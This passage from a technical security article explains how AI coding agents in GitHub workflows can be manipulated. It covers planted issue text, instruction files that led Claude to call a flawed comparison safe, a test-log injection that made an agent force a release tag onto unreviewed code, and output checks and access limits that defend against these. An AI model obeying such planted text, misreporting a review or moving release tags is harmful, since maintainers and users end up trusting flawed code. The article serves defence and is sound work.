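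Agents have also published private material without any attacker involved. Glow's *PixelLeak* reports that more than 13,000 internal images from over 300 organisations became public on GitHub after developers asked coding agents to attach screenshots to their changes. Repository events did not trigger these agents, but the leaks show that an agent can treat a request to attach something for a reviewer as permission to post it publicly, and that organisations may not notice for some time.

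### Harm that needs no secret

An agent with nothing to leak can still annoy or mislead people. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026), which describes the security design of Agentic Workflows, raises the possibility that an agent might add noisy comments to every open issue. People who follow those issues would receive many notifications in the project's name. An outsider could attempt the same from their own account, but a project is more likely to notice and block a stranger than its own bot.

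A malicious link in a bot's comment is more dangerous than noise because readers have a reason to trust the bot. Someone who reports a crash might install a "fix" that the project's official assistant recommends, even if they would ignore the same link from an unknown user. Similarly, if a bot wrongly says that a security flaw doesn't affect the current version, users may postpone an update and the person who found the flaw may stop pursuing it.

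An outsider can influence what a project's bot says even when the model has no tools. Wang and colleagues describe a sample workflow in GitHub's official collection of templates that sends the title and body of each new issue to a model and posts the answer as a comment. The template also pastes the model's answer directly into a shell command, which creates a risk of script injection as well as of a misleading comment.

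Editing issues should be rated riskier than commenting. An outsider can already comment on other people's issues but can edit only their own. An agent with a general editing tool could change the steps in someone else's bug report, remove evidence of a security flaw or insert a link that readers would attribute to the original author. Maintainers can restore the earlier version, but only after somebody notices the change. Judged by authority, reversibility and prior checks, editing is a medium risk even if the agent has no secrets.

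### When commenting is low risk

Commenting is low risk when the maintainers would be willing to publish everything the agent can read. That includes files on the runner, the settings of running programs, its search results and any other repository its credentials can open. If any of these contains a secret, the comment tool should be rated as risky as publishing that secret.

A project can meet this condition and still reply automatically. The agent can read the public code from a copy that contains no saved token, while the model key stays in a separate program that the agent's tools can't read. The agent should have no access to private repositories. *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, from GitHub's research group GitHub Next, describes a setting that limits an agent in Agentic Workflows to public repositories. That limit would have prevented the agent in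 GitLost from reading the private file.

The same feature can restrict the agent to content the project has approved. This suits an agent that works on maintainers' own issues. But an agent that answers strangers has to read what they write, so limiting its access to private material matters more.

The comment tool should also be limited to one new comment per run, on the issue that started the run, so that an outsider can't use the bot to fill the whole project with messages. The bot's account should be clearly labelled as automated, and no other workflow should treat its comments as instructions. Filtering the output can catch some remaining mistakes, such as an unexpected link.

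Under these conditions, an outsider who takes control of the agent can make it post one misleading comment containing only public information. A project might still want a person to check replies about security flaws, because a reader could act on a false answer before a maintainer sees it. For routine requests, such as asking a reporter which version they use, the risk is small enough to let the agent comment by itself.

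## What can go wrong when an agent opens, reviews or merges a pull request?

Unlike a misleading comment, a pull request can change the software, and most projects make their changes this way. An agent that "handles pull requests" may do any of five things: open one, push commits to a branch, review a change, approve it or merge it. The table shows what must still happen after each action before the change reaches users. Moving a release tag is a kind of push, but it has its own row because it can reach users much faster.

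| Action | What changes | What still stands between it and users |
|---|---|---|
| Opening a pull request | The list of proposed changes | Tests, review and the merge |
| Pushing to a side branch | The code in a proposed change | The same, unless someone has already approved the change |
| Pushing to the main branch | The project's current code | The next release, or nothing if the project publishes every change |
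| Moving a release tag | The code that users get under a version's name | Nothing, for anyone who installs by tag |
| Reviewing | What the maintainers believe about a change | The maintainers' own reading, and the merge |
| Approving | The number of approvals a change has | Any other merge requirements, and whoever merges |
| Merging | The project's current code | The next release, or nothing if the project publishes every change |

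These safeguards are optional. If a repository has no rules for its main branch, an agent with a write token can merge a change that nobody has reviewed.

### A proposal in the project's name

In the documentation fork that Microsoft's team observed, the planted issue described the invisible, session-stealing image tag as "diagnostic telemetry" (data the site reports about its use). The agent proposed the change, but Microsoft does not report that anyone merged it.

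The outsider could have opened the same pull request from their own account. Because the agent opened it, the project's bot was listed as the author, and a maintainer who would check a stranger's first contribution line by line may treat the bot's work as routine.

The cover story would also have helped the pull request pass review. The issue asked for telemetry and the tag sent data out, so a reviewer who compared the two would have found that they matched. To see the problem, the reviewer would have had to ask who wanted the telemetry and where the data would go. A reviewer could also have missed the tag itself, because GitHub can display a documentation change as either raw text or a formatted page, and the tag showed up only in the raw text.

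Staged writes reduce this risk but don't remove it. In the version that GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) describes, the separate job can limit how many pull requests the agent opens and filter the text of titles, bodies and comments. GitHub acknowledges that the agent may still produce content that looks legitimate and stays within the limits but is wrong for the project. The telemetry change fits this description fairly well.

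### Does an agent's pull request start other workflows?

Opening a pull request is itself a repository event, so it can start tests and other workflows. The restrictions on `pull_request` workflows for forks don't apply to branches inside the repository, so an agent that puts an outsider's code on such a branch removes those restrictions. If the tests then start automatically, they may run that code with the project's secrets.

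GitHub usually prevents this with a rule meant to avoid endless loops: an event that a workflow causes using its own token generally doesn't start another workflow. GitHub (2022) made an exception for `workflow_dispatch` and `repository_dispatch`, two events designed to let programs start workflows deliberately. An agent whose token can send these events may still be able to start any workflow set to run on them.

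Pull requests became a partial exception in June 2026. According to GitHub's *Bot-created pull requests can run workflows if approved* (2026), workflows can now run on a pull request from `github-actions[bot]`, the account behind the workflow token, once someone with write access approves the run. Previously, workflows could not run on these pull requests, and maintainers sometimes accidentally merged the changes without testing them.

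Approving a run only lets the workflows start; it doesn't approve the change itself. But the proposed code first executes at that point, so the maintainer should read the change before approving the run.

The rule covers only the workflow token. A personal access token lets its holder act as a particular user, so a pull request opened with one starts workflows as if that user had opened it. GitHub's *Triggering CI* gives this as the way to run tests on pull requests from Agentic Workflows. The token of a GitHub App, such as the one Anthropic's component uses by default, also starts workflows.

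A maintainer who is tired of clicking the button has a reason to switch tokens. After the switch, text in a stranger's issue can lead the agent to write code that runs in the project's tests before anyone has looked at it. With that setup, opening a pull request should get the same high risk grade as running commands.

### GitHub's rules for its own agent

GitHub's Copilot cloud agent, earlier called the Copilot coding agent, writes code on request and proposes it as a pull request. GitHub restricts it in several ways:

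- Only people with write access can start it, and it never receives comments from anyone else.
- It can push to a single branch, which is either a new one or that of the pull request where someone mentioned it.
- It opens pull requests as drafts, and cannot mark them as ready, approve them or merge them.
- The person who asked for a pull request cannot approve it.
- Workflows do not run on its changes until someone with write access approves the run.

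The rule about the requester protects projects that require a second person to approve each change. Without it, a developer could have the agent write a change and then be the only person to approve it.

Administrators can remove the last restriction, the approval required before Copilot coding agent's Actions workflows run. GitHub introduced this setting in March 2026 for teams that want test results sooner (*Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows*, 2026). It warns that the setting may allow unreviewed code to gain write access to the repository or reach its secrets.

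These rules restrict what the agent can do more than what it reads. A maintainer can assign it an issue that an outsider wrote, as in Guan's attack on Copilot. GitHub now removes HTML comments, the easiest place to hide instructions, before the agent receives the text, but the agent still reads whatever the outsider wrote in plain view. A successful attack would probably produce a harmful draft pull request, which someone would still have to mark as ready and merge.

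Copilot can also start automatically when someone opens an issue or a pull request. According to GitHub's *About Copilot automations*, this feature is available only in private and internal repositories, and by default it ignores events from people without write access. Pull requests that Copilot opens this way count as the work of whoever set up the automation, so that person can't approve them. Public projects that want an agent to respond to outsiders have to use their own workflows and build comparable limits themselves.

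### Pushing commits and moving tags

Branch protection is a set of rules that GitHub enforces on a branch. These rules typically require every change to the main branch to come through a pull request with passing tests and at least one approval. GitHub rejects an agent's direct push to a branch with these rules unless the owners have exempted the agent's account.

A push to a side branch is mostly harmless until someone approves the code there. If the project keeps approvals after new commits, an agent can then add code that no reviewer has seen. GitHub can cancel approvals after each push, but owners have to turn this on and avoid exceptions like the one Angular made for its bot.

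Rules for a branch don't protect tags. A tag is a name, such as v1.0.0, that points to one recorded state of the code. Users and other projects' workflows often fetch software by tag, so pointing a tag at different code changes what they receive without changing any branch.

In the release-tag attack, Isbarov and colleagues used a workflow in which Claude repairs failed tests. The workflow gave the agent the complete test logs and permission to run any git command. It also told the agent to carry out any deployment steps mentioned in the logs. The researchers got the idea for the attack from another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which they had asked to look for weaknesses.

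The planted error message contained such steps. In all five runs from the repository owner's account, the agent wrote the function that the failing test called for, then forced the v1.0.0 tag onto the new commit. The function had a security flaw, so anyone who installed v1.0.0 afterwards would have received flawed, unreviewed code.

The model was following the workflow's own instructions when it did what was written in the logs, so it was not unusually easy to fool here. The mistake was to trust test output, since anyone who can add a test can decide what it prints.

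The workflow never started when the pull request came from an outsider's fork, because GitHub doesn't fill in the field that identifies such a pull request. Only someone who could already push to the repository could use the attack, so Isbarov and colleagues dropped it from their results.

A second agent might remove that obstacle if it opens pull requests in response to strangers' issues, because its branches are inside the repository and GitHub would fill in the missing field. An outsider would still have to get the failing test into the agent's pull request, and the project's tests would have to run on it. Isbarov and colleagues did not try this combination, but a project that runs both kinds of agent has reason to check for it. Owners can set rules that stop anyone from moving a release tag, which would have blocked the last step in either case.

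### A review that leaves out the flaw

An agent that only reviews can't change any code. Its power comes from what people and other programs do after reading its verdict.

To measure how an outsider could distort that verdict, Isbarov and colleagues wrote a pull request for Flask, a Python toolkit for building websites. The pull request added protection against cross-site request forgery, an attack in which a malicious page makes a visitor's browser send commands to a site where the visitor is logged in. Sites usually protect against this by putting a secret value in each form and checking it when the form is submitted.

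The researchers planted a flaw in that check by comparing the two values with Python's ordinary equality operator, which can stop at the first character that differs. A guess with more correct characters at the start then takes slightly longer to reject, and an attacker who measures these delays may be able to work out the secret piece by piece. Python has a function that avoids this by taking the same time for every guess. A comment above the flawed line wrongly called the comparison constant-time.

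Without an instruction file, Claude noticed the flaw and reported it. The researchers then left the code unchanged but added a CLAUDE.md file to the same pull request, with an instruction not to comment on comparisons in security code, on the grounds that a separate team checked those. Because of this file, Claude stated that the comparison was handled appropriately and reported only unrelated problems.

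In GitInject, all seven models that obeyed instruction files missed the flaw. Three of them (GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash) also missed it when the pull request's description instead contained a fake notice from an internal audit.

The flaw was subtle, and timing attacks over the internet are difficult because network delays vary. The experiment doesn't show whether the same file would have hidden something blatant, such as a line that sends passwords to a stranger. But a project most needs a careful reviewer to catch subtle flaws.

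Taking away the agent's shell does not prevent manipulated reviews, because the agent can produce one by leaving a sentence out of its comment. When the researchers restricted the agent's tools, five of nine attacks on pull requests still worked, and four of those five were manipulated reviews. Removing the agent's permission to merge did not stop those four either. The agent could no longer merge based on its own bad review, but a maintainer would still have read a review that wrongly cleared the pull request.

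A harmful instruction file at least appears in the list of changed files, where a maintainer can see it. But the maintainer has to know that the file may have influenced the agent's review, and that a review reporting no flaws is then no evidence that the code has none.

GitHub has made its own reviewer more exposed to this weakness. Until July 2026, Copilot code review took its instructions from the base branch, which would receive the change. GitHub (2026) then switched it to the head branch, which contains the proposed change, so that developers could test new instructions before merging them. The files it reads there include AGENTS.md and, according to GitHub, CLAUDE.md, GEMINI.md and REVIEW.md. By default, people can use a licence from outside the project to request a Copilot review. GitHub's documentation mentions no exception for forks, so an outsider may be able to supply both the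 code and the reviewer's instructions.

GitInject did not test Copilot's reviewer, which may resist such files better than the agents it did test. The old arrangement gave a stronger guarantee, because the reviewer could not use an outsider's file as guidance until someone had merged it.

### When an agent's approval counts

On GitHub, a reviewer can comment, request changes or approve. If a branch rule requires an approval, a comment saying that the code looks fine does not satisfy it. Authors cannot approve their own pull requests.

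Automation let developers get around the ban on approving their own pull requests. A developer could open a pull request and have a workflow approve it with the workflow token, which met the review requirement without a second person reading the change. GitHub (2022) added a setting that stops such approvals from counting. To avoid breaking existing workflows, it let them count unless an administrator changed the setting, so owners of older projects should check whether these approvals still count.

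Since 1 September 2026, Copilot can also formally approve pull requests. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) describes the feature as a public preview that is off by default. Every Copilot review now includes an opinion on whether the change is ready, but it has no formal effect unless administrators turn approvals on. They can limit approvals to certain file paths, and GitHub cancels Copilot's approval when someone pushes new commits.

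If the rule requires one approval and Copilot's counts, a manipulated review can satisfy it alone. The risk grade for the approval action then rises from medium to high. A project could count Copilot's approval only for low-risk changes, such as spelling fixes in documentation, although the telemetry case shows that even a documentation page can contain a script. It could also require two approvals, so that at least one has to come from a person.

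Any project that accepts Copilot's approvals should consider using the GitHub setting that stops unauthorised people from requesting Copilot reviews. The setting doesn't stop automatic reviews that the project's own rules trigger.

Code-owner review is harder for an agent to satisfy. A file called CODEOWNERS lists the people or teams responsible for particular parts of the project, and a branch rule can require their approval for changes to those parts. GitHub accepts only owners with explicit write access. It also reads the file from the base branch, so an outsider's pull request can't change which owners must approve it.

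The protection from code-owner review depends on which account the agent uses. If a maintainer who is a code owner gives the agent their personal access token, GitHub treats the agent's approval as the maintainer's own, so the record shows that the maintainer approved a change they may never have seen.

### Merging without a person

Merging adds a proposed change to the project's code. An agent can merge directly if its token has write access and the change meets the branch's rules. GitHub can also merge the change itself. If someone turns on auto-merge for a pull request, GitHub merges it as soon as it has the required approvals and test results.

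Auto-merge merges a pull request once its requirements are met, so it is only as safe as those requirements. If they include approval from a person who has read the change, auto-merge only saves that person from coming back later to merge it. But an agent that can give the last missing approval in effect decides when to merge.

Settings that are each reasonable on their own can lead to this without anyone intending it. Suppose an agent opens pull requests in response to strangers' issues, and a workflow turns on auto-merge for all of them because the agent's changes are usually small. In August 2026, GitHub (2026) extended automatic Copilot reviews to bots' pull requests, if the organisation allows reviews for people without a Copilot licence. If the project also accepts Copilot's approvals, an outsider's issue can lead to a change on the main branch with no person involved. The approvals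 and the licence policy are both off by default.

The two agents are also a weaker check than two people would be, because a single piece of planted text can mislead both. The reviewing agent reads a description that the first agent wrote under the outsider's influence, along with any instruction file the first agent added. The Copilot cloud agent's pull requests are safer in this respect, because a person has to mark them as ready and merge them.

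The token also affects how soon harmful code reaches users after a merge. If the agent merges with the workflow token, the merge doesn't start a release workflow that runs on each push to the main branch. The code stays on the main branch until a person's next push or a scheduled release, such as Cline's nightly one, sends it to users. That may give maintainers a few hours to notice. If the agent merges with a personal access token, the release can start within seconds.

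### Files that change later runs

Opening, reviewing or merging a pull request is more dangerous when it changes a workflow file, a dependency list or an agent instruction file. Harmful code in an ordinary source file does damage when someone runs the program, but a change to one of these files alters what the project's automation does from then on, often with credentials that the original agent never had.

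The workflow token normally can't change workflow files, but the Claude GitHub App and some personal access tokens can. GitHub advises reviewers to check Copilot's changes, especially any in the workflow folder, before letting the workflows run.

One new line in a dependency list can add a package whose installation script runs on the runner and on every developer's computer. The change is easy to miss because package managers generate long lists of exact versions that few people read. Copilot's reviewer also skips dependency files such as package.json and Gemfile.lock. A project that lets Copilot approve changes should exclude these files from the permitted paths.

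An agent instruction file becomes more dangerous once it is merged, because every later run loads it, including runs that maintainers start for their own work. It also gets past defences that filter changes by who submitted them. In GitInject, none of the nine attacks on pull requests worked when the agent ignored contributions from people outside a trusted list. But Isbarov and colleagues point out that this filter does not block an instruction file that is already in the project.

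Opening a pull request is therefore a medium risk for ordinary files but a high risk for these three kinds. Any agent that can approve or merge changes to them belongs at the top of the high grade. The same ratings apply to the CODEOWNERS file and to scripts that the build or release process runs.

GitHub lets owners enforce this distinction by file path. GitHub's *Required reviewer rule is now generally available* (2026) describes a rule that requires a named team to approve changes to chosen files, such as two reviews from the security team for changes to login code. A project can apply the rule to workflow files, dependency lists and instruction files, and keep its ordinary rules for the rest. A small project without a security team can get much the same effect by naming one maintainer as the code owner of those files.

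## What happens when other automation acts on the agent's label or summary?

Some projects give the model no tools. It reads an issue and returns a label, a summary or a verdict such as "duplicate", and a script that the maintainers wrote acts on that answer. This design is less safe than it looks, because the script can push code or post a comment even though the model can't, and whoever wrote the issue may have influenced the model's answer.

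Wang and colleagues call this path prompt-to-script. It requires only a model that produces text, whereas the prompt-to-agent path involves an agent misusing its own tools.

### Both paths in OpenAI's labelling workflow

The labelling workflow in openai/codex contains both paths. OpenAI's *Issue Labeler*, the full workflow file as it stood in April 2026, works in three steps once a stranger opens an issue:

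1. The first job runs Codex with a token that can only read code. Besides the stranger's text, the prompt describes 24 labels, such as "bug" and "windows-os".
2. Codex returns its choice. A schema, which is a description of the required format, demands a list of text strings.
3. A second job, whose token can edit issues, checks that the answer contains a list and tries to attach each entry as a label.

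The prompt-to-agent path ends in the first job. A planted instruction could lead Codex to misuse its shell there, but the attacker would gain little because the token is read-only and Codex's default settings protect the model key and block network access.

The 24 labels appear only in the prompt, not in the schema or the script, so the second job will try to attach any label the model names. OpenAI did take other precautions. The script passes each label as a separate value, so the shell never reads it as a command, and it takes the issue number from the event, so the model can't pick a different issue. However, if the model's answer has the wrong format, the script prints it in the run's public log.

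### When a summary becomes a command

GitHub's template for summarising new issues lacked the first of those precautions. It pasted the model's answer into a shell command in single quotation marks, so an apostrophe in the summary ended the quoted text, and the shell treated what followed as part of the command. Even a harmless summary containing the word "doesn't" could break the command.

An attacker needs more luck here than in ordinary script injection because the model has to return the right punctuation in the right place, but it is normal for a summary to quote a passage from an issue. According to Wang and colleagues, GitHub fixed the template in late February 2026 by passing the answer as a variable. The old template defined that variable, but the command didn't use it.

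The job's token could only edit issues and read code, but the job ran on the default branch, so commands in it could also write to the cache that other jobs share. If a project's release job uses that cache, a request to summarise an issue could be the first step towards a malicious release, as in the attack Khan demonstrated on Angular.

### When a label starts something

OpenAI's labelling workflow also runs when someone adds a label called `codex-label`. A stranger could try to trigger another paid run by getting the model to return that label, but this would fail because the workflow's second job adds labels with the workflow token, and labels added that way don't start another workflow. GitHub's *Triggering a workflow* gives two sample workflows that add the same label, and only the one that uses a personal access token triggers other automation.

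Some projects use labels as commands. GitHub's *LabelOps* describes a workflow where adding a "deploy" label to a pull request builds the proposed code and puts it on a preview site. Outsiders can't add labels, so maintainers may think only they can start a deployment. If a script has a model choose labels for new pull requests and applies them with a personal access token, text in a pull request could start that deployment, with whatever credentials the deployment uses.

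The workflow token's restriction doesn't cover every case. GitHub's documentation for its code scanner CodeQL describes a `pull_request_target` workflow that runs when someone opens or updates a pull request, but fetches the contributor's code only if the pull request has a "safe to test" label. According to the documentation, the weakness of this design is that the label stays in place when the contributor changes the code after review. If a model can add the label, there may have been no review at all. Adding it with the workflow token doesn't start the workflow, but the outsider's next push does, and the workflow then fetches the outsider's code because the label is already there.

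GitHub's recent restrictions on `pull_request_target` make this attack harder. The current checkout component also blocks checkout of a fork's code in many `workflow_run` workflows, which start after another workflow, such as one triggered by a pull request.

Automation can also act on an agent's text without any event linking the two. *Specifying and Maintaining Agentic Workflows*, by Khelifi, Oukhay and colleagues (2026), describes three workflows in dotnet/runtime, the repository for Microsoft's .NET software. Every 12 hours, one agent investigates failed tests and files issues about them. A second agent reads those issues, attempts repairs and opens draft pull requests. A third proposes changes to both agents' instructions, and people review those changes before merging them. Each workflow runs on its own schedule and reads what the others have left on GitHub, so the workflow token's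 rule doesn't stop them from acting on each other's output.

Khelifi and colleagues also classified the instructions in 288 files written for GitHub Agentic Workflows and found that 52.1 percent required a status or control action, such as adding a label, closing an issue or starting another workflow. Only 9.4 percent addressed prompt injection. That figure understates the protection because the researchers classified only the prose instructions, and limits on labels go in the configuration above them.

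The risk of labelling, summarising or classifying therefore depends on what the next step does with the output. The table grades the common cases using the same four questions.

| What the model returns | What happens next | Worst likely result | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| A label used only for sorting | A script attaches it | A report lands in the wrong queue | **Low** |
| A summary | A script passes it as a value and posts it | Readers believe a false summary | **Low** |
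| A verdict such as "duplicate" or "spam" | A script closes the issue | Maintainers overlook a real bug | **Medium** |
| A label that another workflow checks | That workflow builds or deploys code | An outsider's code runs with the project's credentials | **High** |
| A summary | A script pastes it into a shell command | An outsider runs commands on the runner | **High** |

Closing issues is a medium risk because strangers can comment on other people's reports. If the model reads those comments, someone could get a genuine security report closed as spam.

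### How Wang and colleagues searched for unsafe workflows

To find out how common these paths are, Wang and colleagues first had to identify which inputs of each AI component become a prompt and which outputs contain the model's answer. They used a language model to extract this from the components' files and documentation. In a sample of 100 components, its results matched the researchers' own reading on 95.9 percent of the details.

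Their program, TaintAWI, then traced text through the 13,392 workflows they had collected. It looked for three things:

- Sources are the places where an outsider's text enters, such as issue titles, comments, branch names and commit messages.
- Sinks are the places where that text can do harm. For prompt-to-agent, the sink is the prompt of an agent with tools. For prompt-to-script, it is an operation that changes something, such as editing an issue or pushing code.
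- Guards are checks that keep outsiders from reaching the model, such as a condition that the author must be a collaborator. A warning in the prompt doesn't count, because the model may disregard it.

TaintAWI raises an alert when text can travel from a source to a sink without passing an effective guard. Tracing text through a model is difficult because the model's answer may not contain any of a stranger's words. The program therefore assumes that a stranger who can write part of the prompt can influence everything the model returns. Without this assumption, it found only 103 of the 496 confirmed cases.

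It found a path from source to sink in 881 workflows, 362 of which had an effective guard. It raised alerts for the other 519. The researchers reviewed every alert by hand and rejected 23 as false alarms. To look for missed cases, they also checked 400 alerts that only other scanners had raised and found 13 real weaknesses.

TaintAWI treats a trusted-label requirement as a guard, but the requirement protects a project only if no model can add that label.

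The four other scanners each recognised 66 to 78 of the 496 cases, and none detected a prompt-to-script path. The comparison favours TaintAWI because all 496 cases came from its own alerts. Even so, a project whose scanner traces input only as far as the prompt could get a clean result when the script that runs next is unsafe.

The researchers prioritized 187 previously unknown cases in projects that seemed to be in use. For 102 of these, the repository had no private channel for reporting a vulnerability. The researchers formally reported the other 85. When they wrote the paper, they had received 26 responses, and 24 cases had been accepted or fixed.

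### What the 496 cases do and don't show

Prompt-to-script appeared in 419 cases (84.5 percent) and prompt-to-agent in 103 (20.8 percent); 26 cases had both. The outsider's text came from an issue's title or body in 429 cases (86.5 percent), from pull requests in 50, from comments in 24, and from branch and commit details in 18.

The possible effects also overlap. An outsider could influence a write to GitHub, such as a label or comment, in 391 cases (78.8 percent) and shell or tool execution in 307 (61.9 percent). File writes appeared in 81 cases (16.3 percent) and outgoing network traffic in four (0.8 percent).

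These figures measure how common a flaw is and are a poor guide to how severe it is. OpenAI's labelling workflow counts as one case, and so does a workflow that lets a stranger's text run as a command. The 61.9 percent doesn't mean that strangers could run any command in 307 projects, since a shell script can use a model's answer safely as a value and still end up with the wrong label. The researchers confirmed the cases by reviewing the workflows, which doesn't establish how often a real model would return what an attacker wanted.

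One component, GitHub's `actions/ai-inference`, accounts for 393 of the 496 cases, or 79.2 percent. It sends a prompt to a model and returns the answer. *The (In)security Landscape of AI-Powered GitHub Actions (Part 2/2)*, from the security company Wiz, lists it as having no shell and no ability to write files or push code. The next table compares each component's confirmed cases with the number of workflows in the study that used it.

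| Component | Workflows using it | Confirmed cases | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| `actions/ai-inference` | 795 | 393 | 49% |
| Google's Gemini CLI Action | 244 | 31 | 13% |
| Anthropic's base component | 227 | 20 | 9% |
| OpenAI's Codex Action | 492 | 14 | 3% |
| Anthropic's Claude Code Action | 5,212 | 13 | 0.2% |

In the table, only the two components with the lowest shares have a built-in check on who starts them. The check probably explains part of the difference, though people may also use the components for different jobs.

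The study's main result reverses when `actions/ai-inference` is excluded. All 103 remaining cases involve prompt-to-agent, and only 26 also involve prompt-to-script. The 84.5 percent figure therefore mostly reflects how people used that one component.

GitHub's summary template explains some of this concentration. Wang and colleagues found the old, unsafe version in 93 of the 519 alerts. Even if all 93 were among the 393 confirmed cases, the other 300 would have another origin. The template's influence may be wider, because the count excludes projects that copied the corrected version. Maintainers could also have copied other examples, such as a GitHub tutorial that uses the same component to check whether a new issue is complete and then comment on it.

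Convenience probably helped too. The component used the GitHub Models service to call models, and that service accepted the credential a workflow already had (Willison, 2026), so a project could add a model without buying access or storing a new key.

GitHub (2026) retired that service on 30 July, after the study, and Willison learned of the closure in August when an automated run failed. The 79.2 percent figure therefore describes the first half of 2026 better than the present. Workflows that depended on the service can't get an answer until their maintainers connect another model. If the maintainers leave the script unchanged when they do, the old weakness will return. If they connect an agent with a shell, they may also add a prompt-to-agent path.

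### Checking the answer before a script uses it

A script should treat a model's answer as untrusted input. For labels, the best check is a fixed list of permitted values, kept in the script or its configuration, where the model can't change it. A typed output applies the same kind of check to a whole answer by declaring which fields the answer may contain and which values each field can have.

Requiring an agent to use a set format does not ensure that other programs can use its output. Microsoft's *Separating Deterministic Extraction from AI Inference in Industrial Summarization* (2026) describes a prototype that summarised shift logs for other programs. Even with no attacker involved, none of its outputs met those programs' requirements, although all were valid JSON, a standard format for structured data.

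Suppose a project wants a model to sort new issues into "bug", "enhancement" and "documentation". The model must return one field containing one of these names. A separate job compares the answer with its own list, takes the issue number from the event and attaches the label only if the answer matches exactly. Otherwise it attaches nothing and logs a fixed error message, so that a rejected answer doesn't become public. For a report of a crash, the results would be:

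| Model's answer | Result |
|---|---|
| "bug" | The script attaches the label |
| "deploy" | The script rejects it, because it is not on the list |
| "bug" followed by a shell command | The script rejects it, because the whole answer must match |
| "bug", with the number of another issue | The script rejects it, because the answer may contain only one field |
| "documentation" | The script attaches the label, although it is wrong |

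GitHub's *Safe Outputs* describes settings in Agentic Workflows that do much of this. Owners can list permitted labels and block others, and the blocked list takes precedence. By default, the system also rejects labels that don't yet exist in the repository. But owners have to write the permitted list themselves. A workflow from kubestellar/console that Khelifi and colleagues reproduce limits the agent to three labelling requests but lists no permitted labels, although its instructions call for only two specific ones.

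The workflow has to check every field the agent returns. In a sample workflow from Google, Gemini read a batch of issues and returned issue numbers with labels for each. Wang and colleagues found that the workflow checked the labels but not the numbers, so an attacker could plant text in one issue to relabel an unrelated issue or pull request. More than 100 other workflows had adopted the sample or a close variant before Google fixed it. Even if a workflow checks that each number belongs to the batch, one issue can still affect the labels of the others. A project can avoid this by giving the model one issue at a time.

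A fixed list doesn't work for free text, but maintainers can often change the task so that the model picks from a list instead. In GitHub's tutorial, the model writes a request for whatever an issue lacks, such as a version number or the steps to reproduce a bug. It could instead return only the names of the missing items, and the script could post sentences that the maintainers wrote in advance. A stranger could then make the bot ask for the wrong item, but couldn't control the wording of the request.

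Wang and colleagues also suggest putting only the issue number in the prompt and having the agent fetch the issue's text with a restricted command. This separates the maintainers' instructions from the outsider's text more clearly, but the model still reads that text, so the script still has to check the model's answer.

### A permitted answer can still be wrong

Validation can't detect that "documentation" is the wrong label for a crash report. An outsider may still be able to get a trivial complaint marked as urgent, or a serious one moved to a queue that nobody reads. The problem is worst when the answer is a verdict. If the only permitted values are "safe" and "unsafe", the check will accept whichever one the attacker wants. Manipulated code reviews succeed for the same reason.

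Maintainers can test a list of permitted labels by assuming that the model always picks the most harmful one. If the list contains only "bug", "enhancement" and "documentation", the worst result is mislabeled issues, which someone can fix later. If it includes "deploy" or "safe to test", a stranger's code could run with the project's credentials, so only people should add those labels.

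## Which technical limits reduce the harm without asking a person?

Maintainers can test a whole workflow the same way as a list of labels, by assuming the model does whatever an outsider wants. The worst result then depends on limits outside the model, such as a token's permissions or a firewall, which planted text cannot change. The table shows which actions each limit makes less risky and which risks remain.

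| Limit | Actions it makes less risky | What an outsider may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Only people with write access can start the agent | All of them | Plant text that a maintainer later asks the agent to read |
| The agent's token can only read | Labelling, editing issues, pushing, merging | Get the agent to reveal what the token can read |
| The agent has few tools | Running commands, fetching web pages | Misuse the remaining tools or distort a review |
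| The agent's environment contains no secrets | Commenting, running commands | Mislead readers, or expose private text |
| The network allows only listed sites | Running commands, fetching web pages | Send data out through a permitted site, including GitHub |
| Untrusted jobs can't write to a shared cache | Running commands | Use any credential in the agent's own job |
| Instruction files come only from the default branch | Reviewing, approving | Put misleading text elsewhere in the change |

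### Filtering people and text

By default, only people with write access can start an agent in GitHub Agentic Workflows, as with Anthropic's and OpenAI's components. GitHub's *Security Best Practices* urges care with the setting that opens a public project's agent to everyone. An organisation can also control who can start an agent through central rules, which GitHub previewed in June and has since made generally available. These rules still apply when a workflow file is misconfigured.

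These rules don't stop a maintainer from starting an agent that reads a stranger's issue. Agentic Workflows therefore has a second filter, based on who wrote the text. When the agent requests an issue or comment from GitHub, a gateway checks the author's relationship to the project and withholds anything below the trust level that the owners chose. GitHub defines four levels, each of which admits more text than the one before:

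- "Merged" admits only merged pull requests and commits on the default branch.
- "Approved" adds text from the project's owners, members and collaborators.
- "Unapproved" adds text from past contributors and people making their first contribution to the project.
- "None" adds everyone else, apart from users the owners have blocked.

Public repositories use "approved" unless their owners choose another level. Someone who reports a bug and has never contributed code is at the lowest level, so the owners of a triage agent would have to choose "none" to let the agent read that person's report. GitHub advises owners who choose "none" to review the workflow's output before applying it.

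The filter can also let through text that an outsider has influenced. Owners can choose a label that gives a stranger's issue "approved" status. If a model can add that label, it is as dangerous as a "safe to test" label. A pull request from a branch inside a public repository also counts as approved. If an agent opens one after reading a stranger's issue, a second agent may read its description as approved text.

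### Limiting what the agent can reach

With a read-only token, the agent can't push, merge or label anything itself. A short list of allowed tools can stop it from running commands, but the list has to cover built-in tools too, since Claude Code's file reader could reach a key that its shell could not. Keeping secrets out of the agent's environment makes the remaining tools safer because they have less to expose.

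GitHub's March roadmap for GitHub Actions (GitHub, 2026) describes attackers repeatedly stealing credentials that have too many permissions and sending them out over an unrestricted network. A network allowlist, which permits connections only to named sites, blocks most of the places the credentials could be sent. But the agent usually still needs access to GitHub, where it can leak the data in a comment. If the list includes a public package index, the agent can also download whatever an outsider has published there.

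The shared cache needs its own limit. In the Angular attack, Khan started from a job with a read-only token and no secrets, and reached a more powerful job by altering cached files. GitHub blocked the most direct version of this attack six months later. According to GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026), a job now gets read-only access to the default branch's cache if non-collaborators can trigger its event. Under this rule, Cline's triage agent, which anyone could start by opening an issue, could not have altered the nightly release job's packages this way.

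The new rule is based on the event that triggers a workflow, not on what the agent reads. Scheduled workflows can still write to the cache, so an agent that reads strangers' new issues every night can still alter it. Owners can close this gap with a newer setting, `cache-mode`, which limits cache access for a single workflow or job. In August, GitHub (2026) changed its code scanner to report cache-poisoning problems only for triggers that can still write to the cache. Owners can't rely on the scanner to find this gap, because its cache-poisoning checks detect unsafe code, not an agent that might obey instructions in an issue.

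### Loading instructions from the trusted branch

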